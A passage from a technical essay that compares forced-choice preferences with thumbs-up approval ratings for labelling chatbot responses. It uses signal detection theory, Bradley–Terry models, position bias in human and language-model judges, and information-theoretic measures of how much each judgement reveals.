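Strictness makes no difference in the last column because it affects both responses equally. If a rater marks every response down by m, the difference becomes (G − m) − (B − m), which is still G − B. The value of m can vary between raters or between pairs without changing any choice. With approval ratings, pooling raters whose criteria have a standard deviation of 1 lowered the share of correct labels from 69% to 64%, but the same raters would still get 76% of their forced choices right.

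An influence on the rater's judgment cancels out only if it affects both responses equally, so a bonus for friendliness stays in the difference between them if only one is friendly.

### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

The subtraction is older than signal detection theory. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published it in 1927 as the law of comparative judgement, and used it to scale things that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. In its general form, the two impressions may have different amounts of noise, s₁ and s₂, and the noise may be correlated. With a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the difference is

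√(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

The difference model is the special case in which s₁ = s₂ = 1 and r = 0. A positive correlation makes forced choice more accurate because errors common to both responses cancel out, just as strictness does. For instance, a rater who misunderstands the prompt may misjudge both responses in the same direction. With r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls from √2 to 1, and accuracy at d′ = 1 rises from 76% to 84%.

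The Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns a reward model's scores into the probability of a preference. Like Thurstone's model, it depends only on a difference, but it uses the logistic curve instead of the bell curve. The two curves have nearly the same shape, so you would need very lopsided pairs to tell which fits better. A rater with d′ = 1 picks the better response 76% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.15 in the Bradley–Terry model. For d′ = 2, the score difference is 2.46.

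### Favouring the first response or the second

The difference model can represent position bias as a bonus, b, added to whichever response comes first. The rater then chooses correctly with probability Φ((d′ + b)/√2) if the good response comes first and Φ((d′ − b)/√2) if it comes second. With d′ = 1 and b = 0.5, accuracy is 85.6% in the favourable order and 63.8% in the other. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* points out that performance in the favoured position overestimates what the observer can do.

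In effect, b is a criterion for the difference between two responses. It is much easier to deal with than the criterion in an approval rating, because a researcher can show the same pair in both orders. Call the two accuracies P₁ and P₂. Converting them to z-scores and adding them removes b, and subtracting them removes d′:

d′ = [z(P₁) + z(P₂)] / √2

b = [z(P₁) − z(P₂)] / √2

In the example, the z-scores are 1.061 and 0.354. Their sum is 1.414, which gives d′ = 1, and their difference is 0.707, which gives b = 0.5. Measuring b, unlike measuring a criterion, doesn't require knowing which response is better. If P₁ is the share of raters who choose response A when it comes first and P₂ the share who choose it when it comes second, the same formulas give the position bias and the perceived difference between A and B.

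Many projects put the responses in random order and average the choices without converting them. This preserves the ranking, since the better response still wins more than half the time however large b is, but it shrinks the margin. In the example, the average accuracy is 74.7% instead of 76.0%, which gives an apparent d′ of 0.94. With b = 2, accuracy would be 98% in one order and 24% in the other, and the average of 61% would give an apparent d′ of only 0.40. Comparing winning margins from two judges with different position biases therefore has much the same problem as comparing approval rates from two raters with different criteria.

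The Bradley–Terry model can include the same correction. A version from 1977 adds a term for the order in which the responses appear. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several language-model judges, builds on that version to keep the judges' position bias out of the estimated quality of the responses.

Swapping the order does not reveal whether the bias arises because the first response seems better than it is or because the rater likes pressing the left button. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, separated these possibilities for a task in which people judged which way a striped pattern tilted. They changed the instructions so that the same perceived tilt called for the opposite key. Of 32 participants, 30 had a biased perception of the tilt and 15 favoured a key. The same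 approach should work for responses if half of the raters are asked to choose the worse one. Raters who overrate the first response would then pick the second more often, while raters who favour the left button would keep pressing it.

### How well the model holds up

Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested the model's assumptions for tasks that show the two stimuli one after the other. They reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories. To compare how people judge two stimuli together with how they judge them one by one, they then ran an experiment in which observers did a forced-choice task and a second task with the same timing, where they gave a separate yes-or-no judgement of each stimulus. They found little support for the claims that forced choice is unbiased and that it leaves sensitivity unchanged. In their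 own experiment, they also rejected the predicted √2 advantage of forced choice over yes–no judgements.

*Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* (Raviv, Lieder and colleagues, 2014) gives an idea of how large these order effects can be. Participants heard two tones, one of which was always a 1,000 Hz reference, and said which was higher. In the first experiment, with 49 people, the reference was always the lower tone, and participants were right 75.5% of the time when it came first and 83.9% when it came second. In the second experiment, with 152 people, the reference could be the lower or the higher tone, and participants were right 84.4% of the time when it came first and 76.2% when it came second.

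A fixed preference for one position can't explain this reversal, and participants in the second experiment showed almost no such preference overall, calling the first tone higher 49.2% of the time. Raviv and colleagues argue that the memory of the first tone drifts towards the average of the tones heard so far. In the second experiment that average was close to the reference, so the reference hardly drifted when it came first, but any other first tone drifted towards the reference, which made the two harder to tell apart.

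If memory for text works similarly, an excellent response would lose some of its advantage when it comes first, and a terrible one would lose some of its disadvantage. A single b would not capture this, because the effect depends on how good the first response is. Raters who can reread the first response should be less affected than people who hear a tone once.

A rater's position bias may also change from pair to pair. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* includes a set of forced choices in which the overall bias was close to zero (c = 0.03) but depended on the previous trial. People tended to pick the same interval again after a correct choice and to switch after an error, with biases between −0.19 and 0.25. Swings of this size would lower accuracy at d′ = 1 by less than half a percentage point. Annotators who never learn whether they were right also can't adjust their choices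 in response.

A more basic question is whether people subtract at all. They might instead approve or disapprove each stimulus separately and guess if both get the same verdict. If raters of chatbot responses did this, their accuracy would be

P(correct) = H(1 − F) + ½[HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)] = ½(1 + H − F)

This is the same as the share of correct labels in approval ratings when half of the responses are good. Forced choice would lose its advantage, and the criterion would matter again. At d′ = 1, an unbiased rater would get 69% right and a very strict one 62%. A rater who checks each response against a list of requirements might well work like this.

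In *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, Pritchett and Murray (2015) tested the two strategies directly. They added random visual noise to their images and worked out which parts of the noise influenced each observer. This let them estimate the observer's evidence for each stimulus on every trial and check how the choice depended on it. In one experiment, three observers each made 9,900 choices about the order of a black disk and a white disk. The difference model fitted all three observers significantly better than the separate-verdicts model.

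In the second experiment, nine observers picked the brighter of two disks shown side by side, and the simple model failed. When the evidence for both disks was weak, the observers needed a larger difference to choose reliably. The researchers suggest that observers also monitored irrelevant parts of the display, whose noise interferes more with weak signals than with strong ones. If something similar happens with text, the same difference in quality could be harder to see between two poor responses than between two good ones.

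The evidence on the √2 advantage is mixed. Langley (2006) reports in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* that studies of detection confirm it, but that it sometimes fails when people discriminate between stimuli. In recognition memory, Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002) found in *Separating sensitivity from response bias* that the traditional signal-detection model gave distorted estimates of accuracy when they applied it to both yes–no and forced-choice tests.

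Unequal curve widths may be part of the reason. Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009), in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, compared three models on both kinds of test, and the one that lets the two curves differ in width did best. If one curve has a width of 1 and the other a width of s, √2 becomes √(1 + s²). For example, if the curve for bad responses is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for good ones and their centres are 1 apart, forced-choice accuracy is 71%, compared with 76% for equal widths. Strictness still cancels out, because the subtraction removes it whatever the shape of the curves.

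### Raters who can't decide

In the difference model, the rater always has a preference, however slight. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) proposes instead that people are undecided whenever the difference falls in a zone around zero. If they have to choose, they guess, and they may guess one position more often than the other.

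Suppose the zone runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and d′ is 1. The rater prefers the better response in 64% of pairs, prefers the worse one in 14%, and is undecided in 22%. If this rater always guesses "first" when undecided, accuracy is 86% when the better response comes first and 64% when it comes second. The rater in the earlier example with b = 0.5 had the same accuracy in each order, so we could not tell the two raters apart from any number of forced choices.

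With less extreme guessing, the two accounts give different estimates of sensitivity. If the zone runs from −1.5 to 1.5, the rater is undecided in 60% of pairs. If the rater then guesses "first" four times out of five, accuracy is 84% when the better response comes first and 48% when it comes second. Correcting these figures for position bias gives a d′ of 0.68, although the true value is 1. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reports the same problem with real data, where the two accounts fitted forced choices equally well but implied meaningfully different sensitivities.

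Offering a "no preference" option could show whether position bias comes from guessing or from a real bonus that raters give the first response. If it comes from guessing and the zone of indecision is centred on zero, undecided raters will use the option, and the remaining choices will no longer depend on the order. In the first example, raters would then choose the better response in 64% of pairs, the worse one in 14% and neither in 22%, whichever came first. If raters give the first response a real bonus, the remaining choices should still favour it.

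*The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) tested this in a detection experiment that recorded guesses separately, and the position bias disappeared once the guesses were set aside. Pritchett and Murray, however, found no sign of an undecided zone in their three observers who judged black and white disks, though their method would have missed a zone about as narrow as its measurement error. The 2017 version of the guessing account is harder to refute because it also allows the zone to lie off-centre, in which case some position bias would remain even with a third option.

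García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also simulated 2,000 observers who each made 880 judgements under every procedure. Estimates of sensitivity were more accurate when the observers could report indecision than when they had to guess. Forced choices gave very poor estimates of where the undecided zone began and ended.

People may still guess when they can answer "no preference". Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, played 92 volunteers pairs of recordings that different systems had cleaned of noise. The volunteers expressed a preference in 68% of trials. In a separate test, they had to find the odd one out of three recordings, two of which were identical, and they succeeded 70% of the time. Since a third of guesses would be right, this suggests that they heard a difference in only about 55% of trials. So they may have expressed some preferences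 between recordings they couldn't tell apart, although finding the odd one out of three is harder than comparing two.

The "no preference" option has the drawback of bringing back a kind of criterion. The raters in the two examples above have the same sensitivity, but one would choose "no preference" for 22% of pairs and the other for 60%. The share of "no preference" answers therefore depends on how sure raters want to be before choosing a response, as well as on how similar the responses are. But unlike a criterion for approval, a "no preference" zone centred on zero favours neither response.

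### Position bias in judgements of text

Human annotators seem to have little position bias when they compare responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, annotators preferred the second response more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points. The researchers note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so some of the gap could reflect quality. Even if the pairs were evenly matched and the whole gap were bias, b would be only about 0.09 in size. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analysed the choices of people who picked the second response almost exactly half of the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order reversed, and the human verdicts stayed the same in over 90% of them.

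People show clear preferences for a position when the options don't differ. *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise* describes a test in which listeners chose between three sounds that were in fact identical. They picked the first 38% of the time, the second 34% and the third 29%, and 15 of the 17 listeners preferred some position.

Language model judges are usually much worse than people in this respect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge? (2025)* tested three small models on 1,120 pairs. When the two responses were swapped, the verdict failed to reverse in 25% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Eight model judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses that contain advertising, had an average error rate of 31% after a swap, and the best had 24%. But the model judge in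 *PARIKSHA* was over 90% consistent, like the human annotators.

Noise can change a judge's verdict when the responses are swapped, even if the judge has no position bias. An unbiased judge with d′ = 1 picks the better response 76% of the time, so if the noise is independent in the two orders, it will pick the same position both times in 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 36% of pairs. Half of these would be the first position twice and half the second position twice. A position bias makes these shares unequal.

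By this measure, many judges are biased. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, the judges chose whichever response came first in both orders for 15.0% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for only 4.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite bias among judges of text summaries. Order affected Claude-Haiku-4.5 in 908 cases, and it chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, split more evenly at 68 to 38.

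The direction of position bias can differ even within one family of models. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training language models on preferences from other language models, used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 to judge pairs of summaries. The largest chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. A developer who never swapped the order would have passed these biases on to the training labels.

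Position bias affects close pairs most, as the difference model predicts. With b = 0.5, moving a response from second place to first raises its chance of winning from 36% to 64% if the two are equally good, but only from 96% to 99% if it is 3 standard deviations better. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators (2023)* reports that GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on order when it scored the two responses within a point of each other. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning (2026)*, a survey, also describes position bias as strongest when the quality gap is small. Good models tend to produce close pairs, so position bias may matter more as the models being compared improve.

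Averaging over both orders can then produce misleading differences between conditions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 sets of choices that language models had made between human-written and model-written texts. Position alone decided between 8% and 84% of the items (median 40%). Llama 3.1 70B chose by position for 72% of its own product descriptions but only 26% of those by other models. This lowered the rate at which it chose its own descriptions from 83% to 63%, which made the model appear to dislike its own writing. The apparent dislike disappeared among the items it decided the same way in both orders.

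### Choices that go in circles

The difference model places every response on a single scale, which rules out some patterns of choice, such as raters usually preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If raters prefer A to B 76% of the time and B to C 76% of the time, then A and C are 2 standard deviations apart, and the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 92% of the time.

Single choices can still form a circle by chance. If three responses are equally good and a rater compares each pair once, there are eight possible outcomes, and two of them are circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. So a rater who guesses will produce a circle a quarter of the time. A circle is evidence against the model only if it persists over many repetitions.

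Majority preferences can be circular even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, perhaps because they weigh accuracy, clarity and brevity differently. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each response one score can't represent this circle, so it must get at least one of the three majorities wrong. Approval rates can't form a circle, because each response has its own rate. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment (2026)* cites evidence that individual language-model judges also have circular preferences.

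## How much information each judgement carries

The accuracy figures for forced choices (76% at d′ = 1) and approval ratings (at most 69%) aren't directly comparable, because a forced choice covers two responses rather than one. A fairer comparison would apply both procedures to the same pair of responses and measure how much we learn from each about which response is better.

The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If we know that one of two responses is better but have no idea which, one bit would settle it. A judgement that may be wrong supplies less. Its mutual information with the truth is our uncertainty before the judgement minus our average uncertainty after it. If we believe with probability p that a particular response is the better one, our uncertainty in bits is

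h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A binary label can carry at most one bit of information, and most carry far less. If p is the probability of one of the two answers, the label carries one bit when p = 0.5 and none when p is 0 or 1. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), which compares ways of collecting human judgements on whether words are positive or negative, an algorithm needed 1,310 binary labels to reach 75% accuracy.

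### Which of two responses is better

Suppose one response is good and the other bad, d′ = 1, the noise in the two impressions is equal and independent, and the rater has no position bias. Before any judgement, each response is equally likely to be the good one.

In a forced choice, the rater is right with probability 0.760. Since h(0.760) = 0.795, the choice supplies 1 − 0.795 = 0.205 bits.

Now suppose the rater gives each response a separate approval rating, with the criterion at the midpoint. The hit rate is 0.691 and the false-alarm rate is 0.309, so there are three possible results:

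- The rater approves only the better response, with probability 0.691 × 0.691 = 0.478.
- The rater approves only the worse response, with probability 0.309 × 0.309 = 0.095.
- The rater gives both the same label, with probability 0.427.

Two identical labels give no information about which response is better, because they are equally likely whichever one is better. In the other 57.3% of pairs, the approved response is the better one with probability 0.478/0.573 = 0.834. The binary entropy h(0.834) is 0.649, so each of these pairs supplies 1 − 0.649 = 0.351 bits. The average over all pairs is 0.573 × 0.351 = 0.201 bits.

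The same steps give the other rows of this table. In the last two rows, criteria vary between raters with a standard deviation of 1 around the midpoint, and the analyst doesn't know each rater's criterion.

| Judgements of one pair | Pairs that get a verdict | Correct verdicts among them | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | 100% | 76.0% | 0.205 |
| Two approval ratings, c = 0 | 57.3% | 83.4% | 0.201 |
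| Two approval ratings, c = 1 or −1 | 33.4% | 86.2% | 0.140 |
| Two approval ratings, criteria vary, one rater judges both | 39.8% | 84.7% | 0.152 |
| Two approval ratings, criteria vary, two raters judge one each | 53.8% | 75.7% | 0.107 |

With an ideal criterion, approval ratings lose only 2% of the information in a forced choice. They take two clicks instead of one, but the rater has to read both responses either way. Variation in criteria accounts for 0.094 of the 0.098 bits that separate the first row from the last, and the switch to approval ratings accounts for the other 0.004.

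Approval ratings carry nearly as much information as forced choice, despite their much lower accuracy, because identical labels are a sign that the rater saw little difference between the responses. A developer who knows which pairs are undecided can rely on the verdicts for the others, which are right 83% of the time. If the developer instead broke the ties by tossing a coin, 69% of all verdicts would be right and the information would fall to 0.109 bits. A rater making a forced choice would discard the same information by judging each response separately and guessing when the two verdicts agreed, as in one of the strategies that Pritchett and Murray tested.

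These results agree with what statisticians have found about the two designs. Düvel and Kopiez write that a study in which participants label both members of each pair separately needs only slightly more people than a forced-choice study to detect the same effect. The significance test they recommend for such data uses only the pairs whose members got different labels.

Neither procedure captures all of the rater's evidence. Observing that evidence directly for both responses would give us 0.29 bits, so even a forced choice discards about 30% of the information. The pattern is similar for responses that are easier to tell apart. At d′ = 3, a forced choice supplies 0.88 bits, two approval ratings with c = 0 supply 0.83, and two with c = 1 supply 0.67.

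### Small differences

Developers often have to compare responses that are nearly equal, and for such small differences Fisher information is more convenient than bits. It measures how precisely the data can determine a quantity. After N independent judgements, the variance of a good estimate is about 1/(N × I), where I is the Fisher information in one judgement.

If we could read the rater's evidence directly, one look at a response would provide 1 unit of Fisher information about its average evidence, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An approval label provides

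φ(c)² / [Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))]

where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c, and c is the distance from the response's average evidence to the criterion. The numerator depends on how many impressions cross the criterion when quality rises slightly. There are many near the peak of the curve and few in its tail. The denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no label.

| Distance to the criterion | Fisher information in one approval rating | Ratings needed, relative to c = 0 |
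|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 4.9 |

The first value is exactly 2/π. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) finds the same fraction for a physical measurement reduced to one bit by a centred threshold. No other binary label could keep more information, because *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that a one-bit message about a normally distributed measurement never keeps more than 2/π of the Fisher information, even if each message can depend on the earlier ones.

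A forced choice provides 1/π, or about 0.32, units of information about the difference between two responses. Two approval ratings at c = 0 provide the same amount, so the 2% loss in the first table disappears as the difference shrinks. The two ratings provide only 0.22 units at c = 1 and 0.07 at c = 2. A rater who approves of almost nothing or almost everything therefore tells a developer very little about which of two ordinary responses is better.

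These figures apply when the criterion is known, but a developer usually has to estimate it from the same labels. Suppose a developer measures a rater's sensitivity with equal numbers of known good and bad responses, and the true d′ is 1. Estimating the criterion as well requires no extra ratings if it is at the midpoint. The same precision takes 16% more ratings if the criterion is one standard deviation from the midpoint, and 90% more if it is two. Radio engineers have the same problem with cheap receivers that record only whether a signal is above or below a threshold. *Performance Analysis for Pilot-based 1-bit Channel Estimation with Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2016) found that an unknown threshold can matter a lot, especially when it isn't close to zero.

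### Responses to different prompts

The discussion so far has assumed that both responses answer the same prompt. A forced choice guarantees this, but approval ratings are often unpaired, with only one response judged per prompt. Prompts differ in difficulty. Almost any chatbot can name the capital of France, but very few chatbot limericks will please anyone.

An easy prompt affects an approval rating in the same way as a low criterion, because both make approval more likely whichever model wrote the response. We can therefore reuse the last two rows of the first table. Suppose one model's responses are better than another's by d′ = 1 on every prompt, and prompt difficulty varies with a standard deviation of τ = 1, in units of the noise in one judgement. If all raters use the criterion that is ideal for a prompt of average difficulty, a pair of approval ratings gives 0.152 bits about which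 model is better when both models answer the same prompt, but 0.107 bits when they answer different prompts.

If raters' criteria vary as well, the variances add, and the standard deviation of the noise in each rating grows from 1 to √(1 + σ² + τ²). With σ = τ = 1 and a different rater for each response, the two ratings supply 0.073 bits. That is a little over a third of what one rater would supply by choosing between two responses to the same prompt, because the rater's strictness and the prompt's difficulty then cancel out.

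Averages over many prompts show the same cost. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the variance of the difference between two models' average scores when both models answer the same n questions:

variance = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

If each model answers different questions, the covariance is zero and the last term drops out. In one of the paper's examples, pairing lowers the variance by a third. Suppose raters approve 64% of one model's responses and 60% of another's, with 500 prompts per model. The standard error of the 4-point gap is 3.1 points if the prompts differ. If the prompts are the same and the two models' labels have a correlation of one third, it falls to 2.5 points, the same reduction that 50% more ratings would give.

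Pairing does not remove the randomness in what a model writes. Most chatbots give a different response each time, and any one response may happen to be poor. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separated this randomness from the variation between questions and found that the randomness was typically larger in paired comparisons of models. In one example, the difference between two models was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per question, and 3.5 after averaging each question's predictions over five successive versions of the model. A forced choice between one response from each model is also subject to this randomness, so a developer may need to sample several responses per prompt whether raters approve single responses or choose between two.

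### Why yes–no tasks can be more efficient

Psychophysicists have long known that yes–no tasks measure a person's threshold for seeing a light more precisely than forced choices do, which seems to contradict these calculations. According to *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, the standard deviation of a yes–no estimate is about 25–50% of a forced-choice estimate's for the same number of trials. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of trials, the forced-choice task would need between 4 and 16 times as many trials to match it. *Are you sure?*, a study of visual testing, gives a lower figure of about twice as many.

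In a forced-choice detection task, one of the two intervals contains the light and the other is blank. Someone who sees nothing will still be right half the time, so any single correct choice may be a lucky guess. As the light gets brighter, accuracy can rise only from 50% to 100%, whereas the share of "yes" judgements in a yes/no task can rise from nearly 0% to 100%.

Signal detection theory offers a more general explanation. In a yes–no task, the observer compares a noisy impression with a criterion, which adds no noise if it is steady. In a forced choice, the observer compares that impression with a second noisy one, from the blank. A yes–no judgement can therefore provide up to 0.64 units of Fisher information about d′, and a forced choice at most 0.32. This factor of two matches the milder figure.

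The experimenter already knows that the blank contains no signal, so having the observer judge it adds no information. When we compare two responses, we don't know the quality of either, so we have to rate both. Each rating gives twice as much information about one response as a forced choice does, but we need two ratings, so the advantage disappears.

The precision of a yes–no threshold is also partly misleading, because the estimate mixes the observer's eyesight with their strictness about saying yes, as the early threshold measurements did. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* describes how to estimate this criterion and the threshold together. In simulations, about 25 trials were enough for reasonable precision. But the method requires the experimenter to know how strong each stimulus was and the observer's criterion to stay constant during the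 session. A company with thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can rarely count on either condition.

A steady criterion has an advantage when there are many responses to rank, because each rating helps to place a response relative to all the others. If the responses answer the same prompt and differ only slightly, and the criterion is steady and close to all of them, a hundred approval ratings rank them about as precisely as a hundred forced choices. Raters read one hundred responses for the approval ratings and two hundred for the forced choices. If the criterion varies from rating to rating with σ = 1, the same precision takes twice as many approval ratings, so raters read two hundred responses with either method.

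Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine both kinds of judgement to pick the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models. They treat a thumbs-up as a comparison between an item and a threshold, and count uncertainty about the threshold as part of the noise. A few ratings can show roughly where an item stands, whereas early comparisons may waste effort on ranking weak candidates against each other. Comparisons become more useful once the good candidates are known. This fits the Fisher information above, because the best candidates will usually be so far above an ordinary criterion that nearly all of them get a thumbs-up, and ratings then do little to distinguish them.

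### Seven tasks with scores and comparisons

All these calculations assume that the rater's evidence is equally noisy in both procedures, but comparing two things may be easier than judging one. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers, such as the distance between two cities in miles, or to pick the larger of two, such as the pair of cities that was further apart.

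To measure both versions the same way, the researchers turned each person's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number. They counted a tie as half an error. Two tasks, on the relevance of search results and the quality of advertising taglines, had no correct answers, so for those tasks "error" means how often people disagreed with each other.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) revised the most striking earlier result, which was for city distances. The error rates were originally reported as 17% for people's direct comparisons and 46% for comparisons derived from their numbers. The revised table reduced this gap from 29 points to 3. It also reversed the result for taglines, where the original error rates were almost equal, at 29% and 31%.

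| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18%, revised to 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46%, revised to 20% | 84 s | 305 s, revised to 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31%, revised to 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22%, revised to 31% | 27%, revised to 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
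| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46%, revised to 42% | 144 s, revised to 316 s | 525 s |
| Taglines | 29%, revised to 44% | 31%, revised to 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

In the revised figures, comparisons still produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but the difference was large only for circles and piano notes. With about 50 people per version, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Comparisons were faster in every task, but the times are for whole tasks, not single judgements, and people may have made different numbers of judgements in the two versions.

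The results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, although it seems to rule them out. The inequality states that processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data, so comparisons derived from numbers can't be more informative than those numbers. But people who compare two circles directly needn't estimate each area and subtract. Shah and colleagues suggest that they use a different mental process, which can have less noise. For the same reason, the inequality doesn't settle whether forced choices or approval ratings are more informative.

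Under the difference model, comparing two separate scores should be exactly as accurate as comparing two things directly, if the noise is the same. The lower error rates of direct comparison for circles and piano notes therefore suggest either that each impression is less noisy or that the two impressions share errors that cancel out. A person's general tendency to give high or low scores can't explain the gap, because the researchers compared each person's scores only with that person's other scores.

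The researchers also pooled the judgements of five randomly chosen people for three of the tasks and estimated the value of every item. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three. The rank correlation with the truth was 0.28 for comparisons and 0.13 for numbers in the spelling task, and 0.51 and 0.30 for piano notes. Results were more mixed for the accuracy of the estimated values. The squared error was about the same for spelling mistakes (0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with numbers), but lower with comparisons for piano notes (0.444 and 0.508).

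City distances again showed the largest gap, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.09, but these may come from the older data. The figure appears unchanged in the 2015 paper, and a correlation of 0.09 is hard to reconcile with people putting only 20% of consecutive pairs in the wrong order.

### When comparisons beat numbers

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about when comparisons give the smaller error. Suppose that people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items. Let σc be the standard deviation of the noise in one number and σo that of the noise in one comparison. In the worst case, numbers leave an average squared error per item of

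σc² × d/n

For comparisons, the error is σo² × d/n times a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the better method depends only on the noise and the spread of the items. A project can therefore test each method on a small sample of items with known values, measure the noise, and choose a method before paying for the rest.

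The theorem only narrows the factor to a very wide range. If every item's quality is within one σo of the average, the factor is between about 0.00002 and 10,000. Comparisons are then guaranteed to do better only if the noise in the numbers is about 100 times as large as the noise in the comparisons. The 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

For many items that differ only slightly, the Fisher information gives a more usable boundary. Comparisons are more informative than numerical estimates if σo is less than 1.13 times σc. If a comparison were just the difference between two numbers with independent noise, σo would be 1.41 times σc, and numerical estimates would be more informative. Converting the revised error rates with the difference model gives a ratio of σo to σc of about 0.9 for circles and piano notes and about 1.2 for ages and city distances. These ratios are rough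 because the conversion treats all pairs in a task as equally hard. They suggest that comparisons were more informative per judgement for circles and piano notes and slightly less informative for ages and city distances, where their greater speed may have made up for it.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains less detail than a number between 0 and 100, so we might expect comparisons to do better against approval ratings than they did against numerical ratings here. That is certain only if the approval label is a cut-off applied to the same number. The noise in direct yes-or-no answers may differ from the noise in numerical ratings.

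### When both kinds of judgement are biased

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, studied ratings that are biased as well as noisy. In their model, a system must learn which action is best in each situation, as a chatbot must learn which response is best for each prompt. Raters give numbers, and a bias function distorts the true values without changing their order. If the function squares the true value, as in their example, two poor responses worth 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and becomes much harder to detect.

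This slows learning. With the squared bias, in some cases the loss from choosing the wrong action shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4), even if raters see every option equally often. With unbiased preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. To halve the loss, a developer would need 16 times as many ratings but only about 4 times as many preferences.

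Preferences win here partly because the model gives them no bias. When Ji and colleagues applied the same bias function to preferences, the provable advantage disappeared. For a choice between two actions with average ratings between 0 and 1, their theorem states that

ratings needed / preferences needed < 0.25σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. Ratings would then need fewer judgements whenever σ is 2 or less, and a σ of 2 is twice the width of the whole scale.

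The constant looks too favourable to ratings. For normally distributed noise, a direct calculation gives a ratio close to σ², so ratings would need fewer judgements only when σ is below about 1. The model also makes preferences very noisy. Because values can differ by at most 1, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people would prefer the best possible response to the worst possible one only 73% of the time. If people instead formed a preference by comparing two impressions, each as noisy as a rating, preferences would need about a fifth fewer judgements than ratings when the gap is small, though each preference would require reading two responses. Still, the theorem shows that preferences have no automatic advantage, because the result depends on how much bias and noise each procedure has.

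Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference-based training that human preferences probably contain less bias and noise than ratings. This is plausible but indirect, because preferences may have succeeded for other reasons, such as better algorithms or more data. Their model also leaves out constant shifts in the ratings, the main subject of the calculations above, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change which action is best. That is correct for a single rater who is always equally strict, but not when raters who differ in strictness each judge one of the responses.

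## What approval ratings keep that forced choice discards

The subtraction that removes a rater's strictness from a forced choice also removes the level, which is how good the two responses are on average. Approval ratings keep some information about level, though only relative to the rater's criterion. Forced choice may also give too much weight to small or irrelevant differences, which can look important when two responses are side by side.

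### Why comparisons can't establish level

Let q₁ and q₂ be the qualities of two responses, meaning the average evidence that each gives a rater. Under the difference model,

P(first preferred to second) = Φ((q₁ − q₂)/√2)

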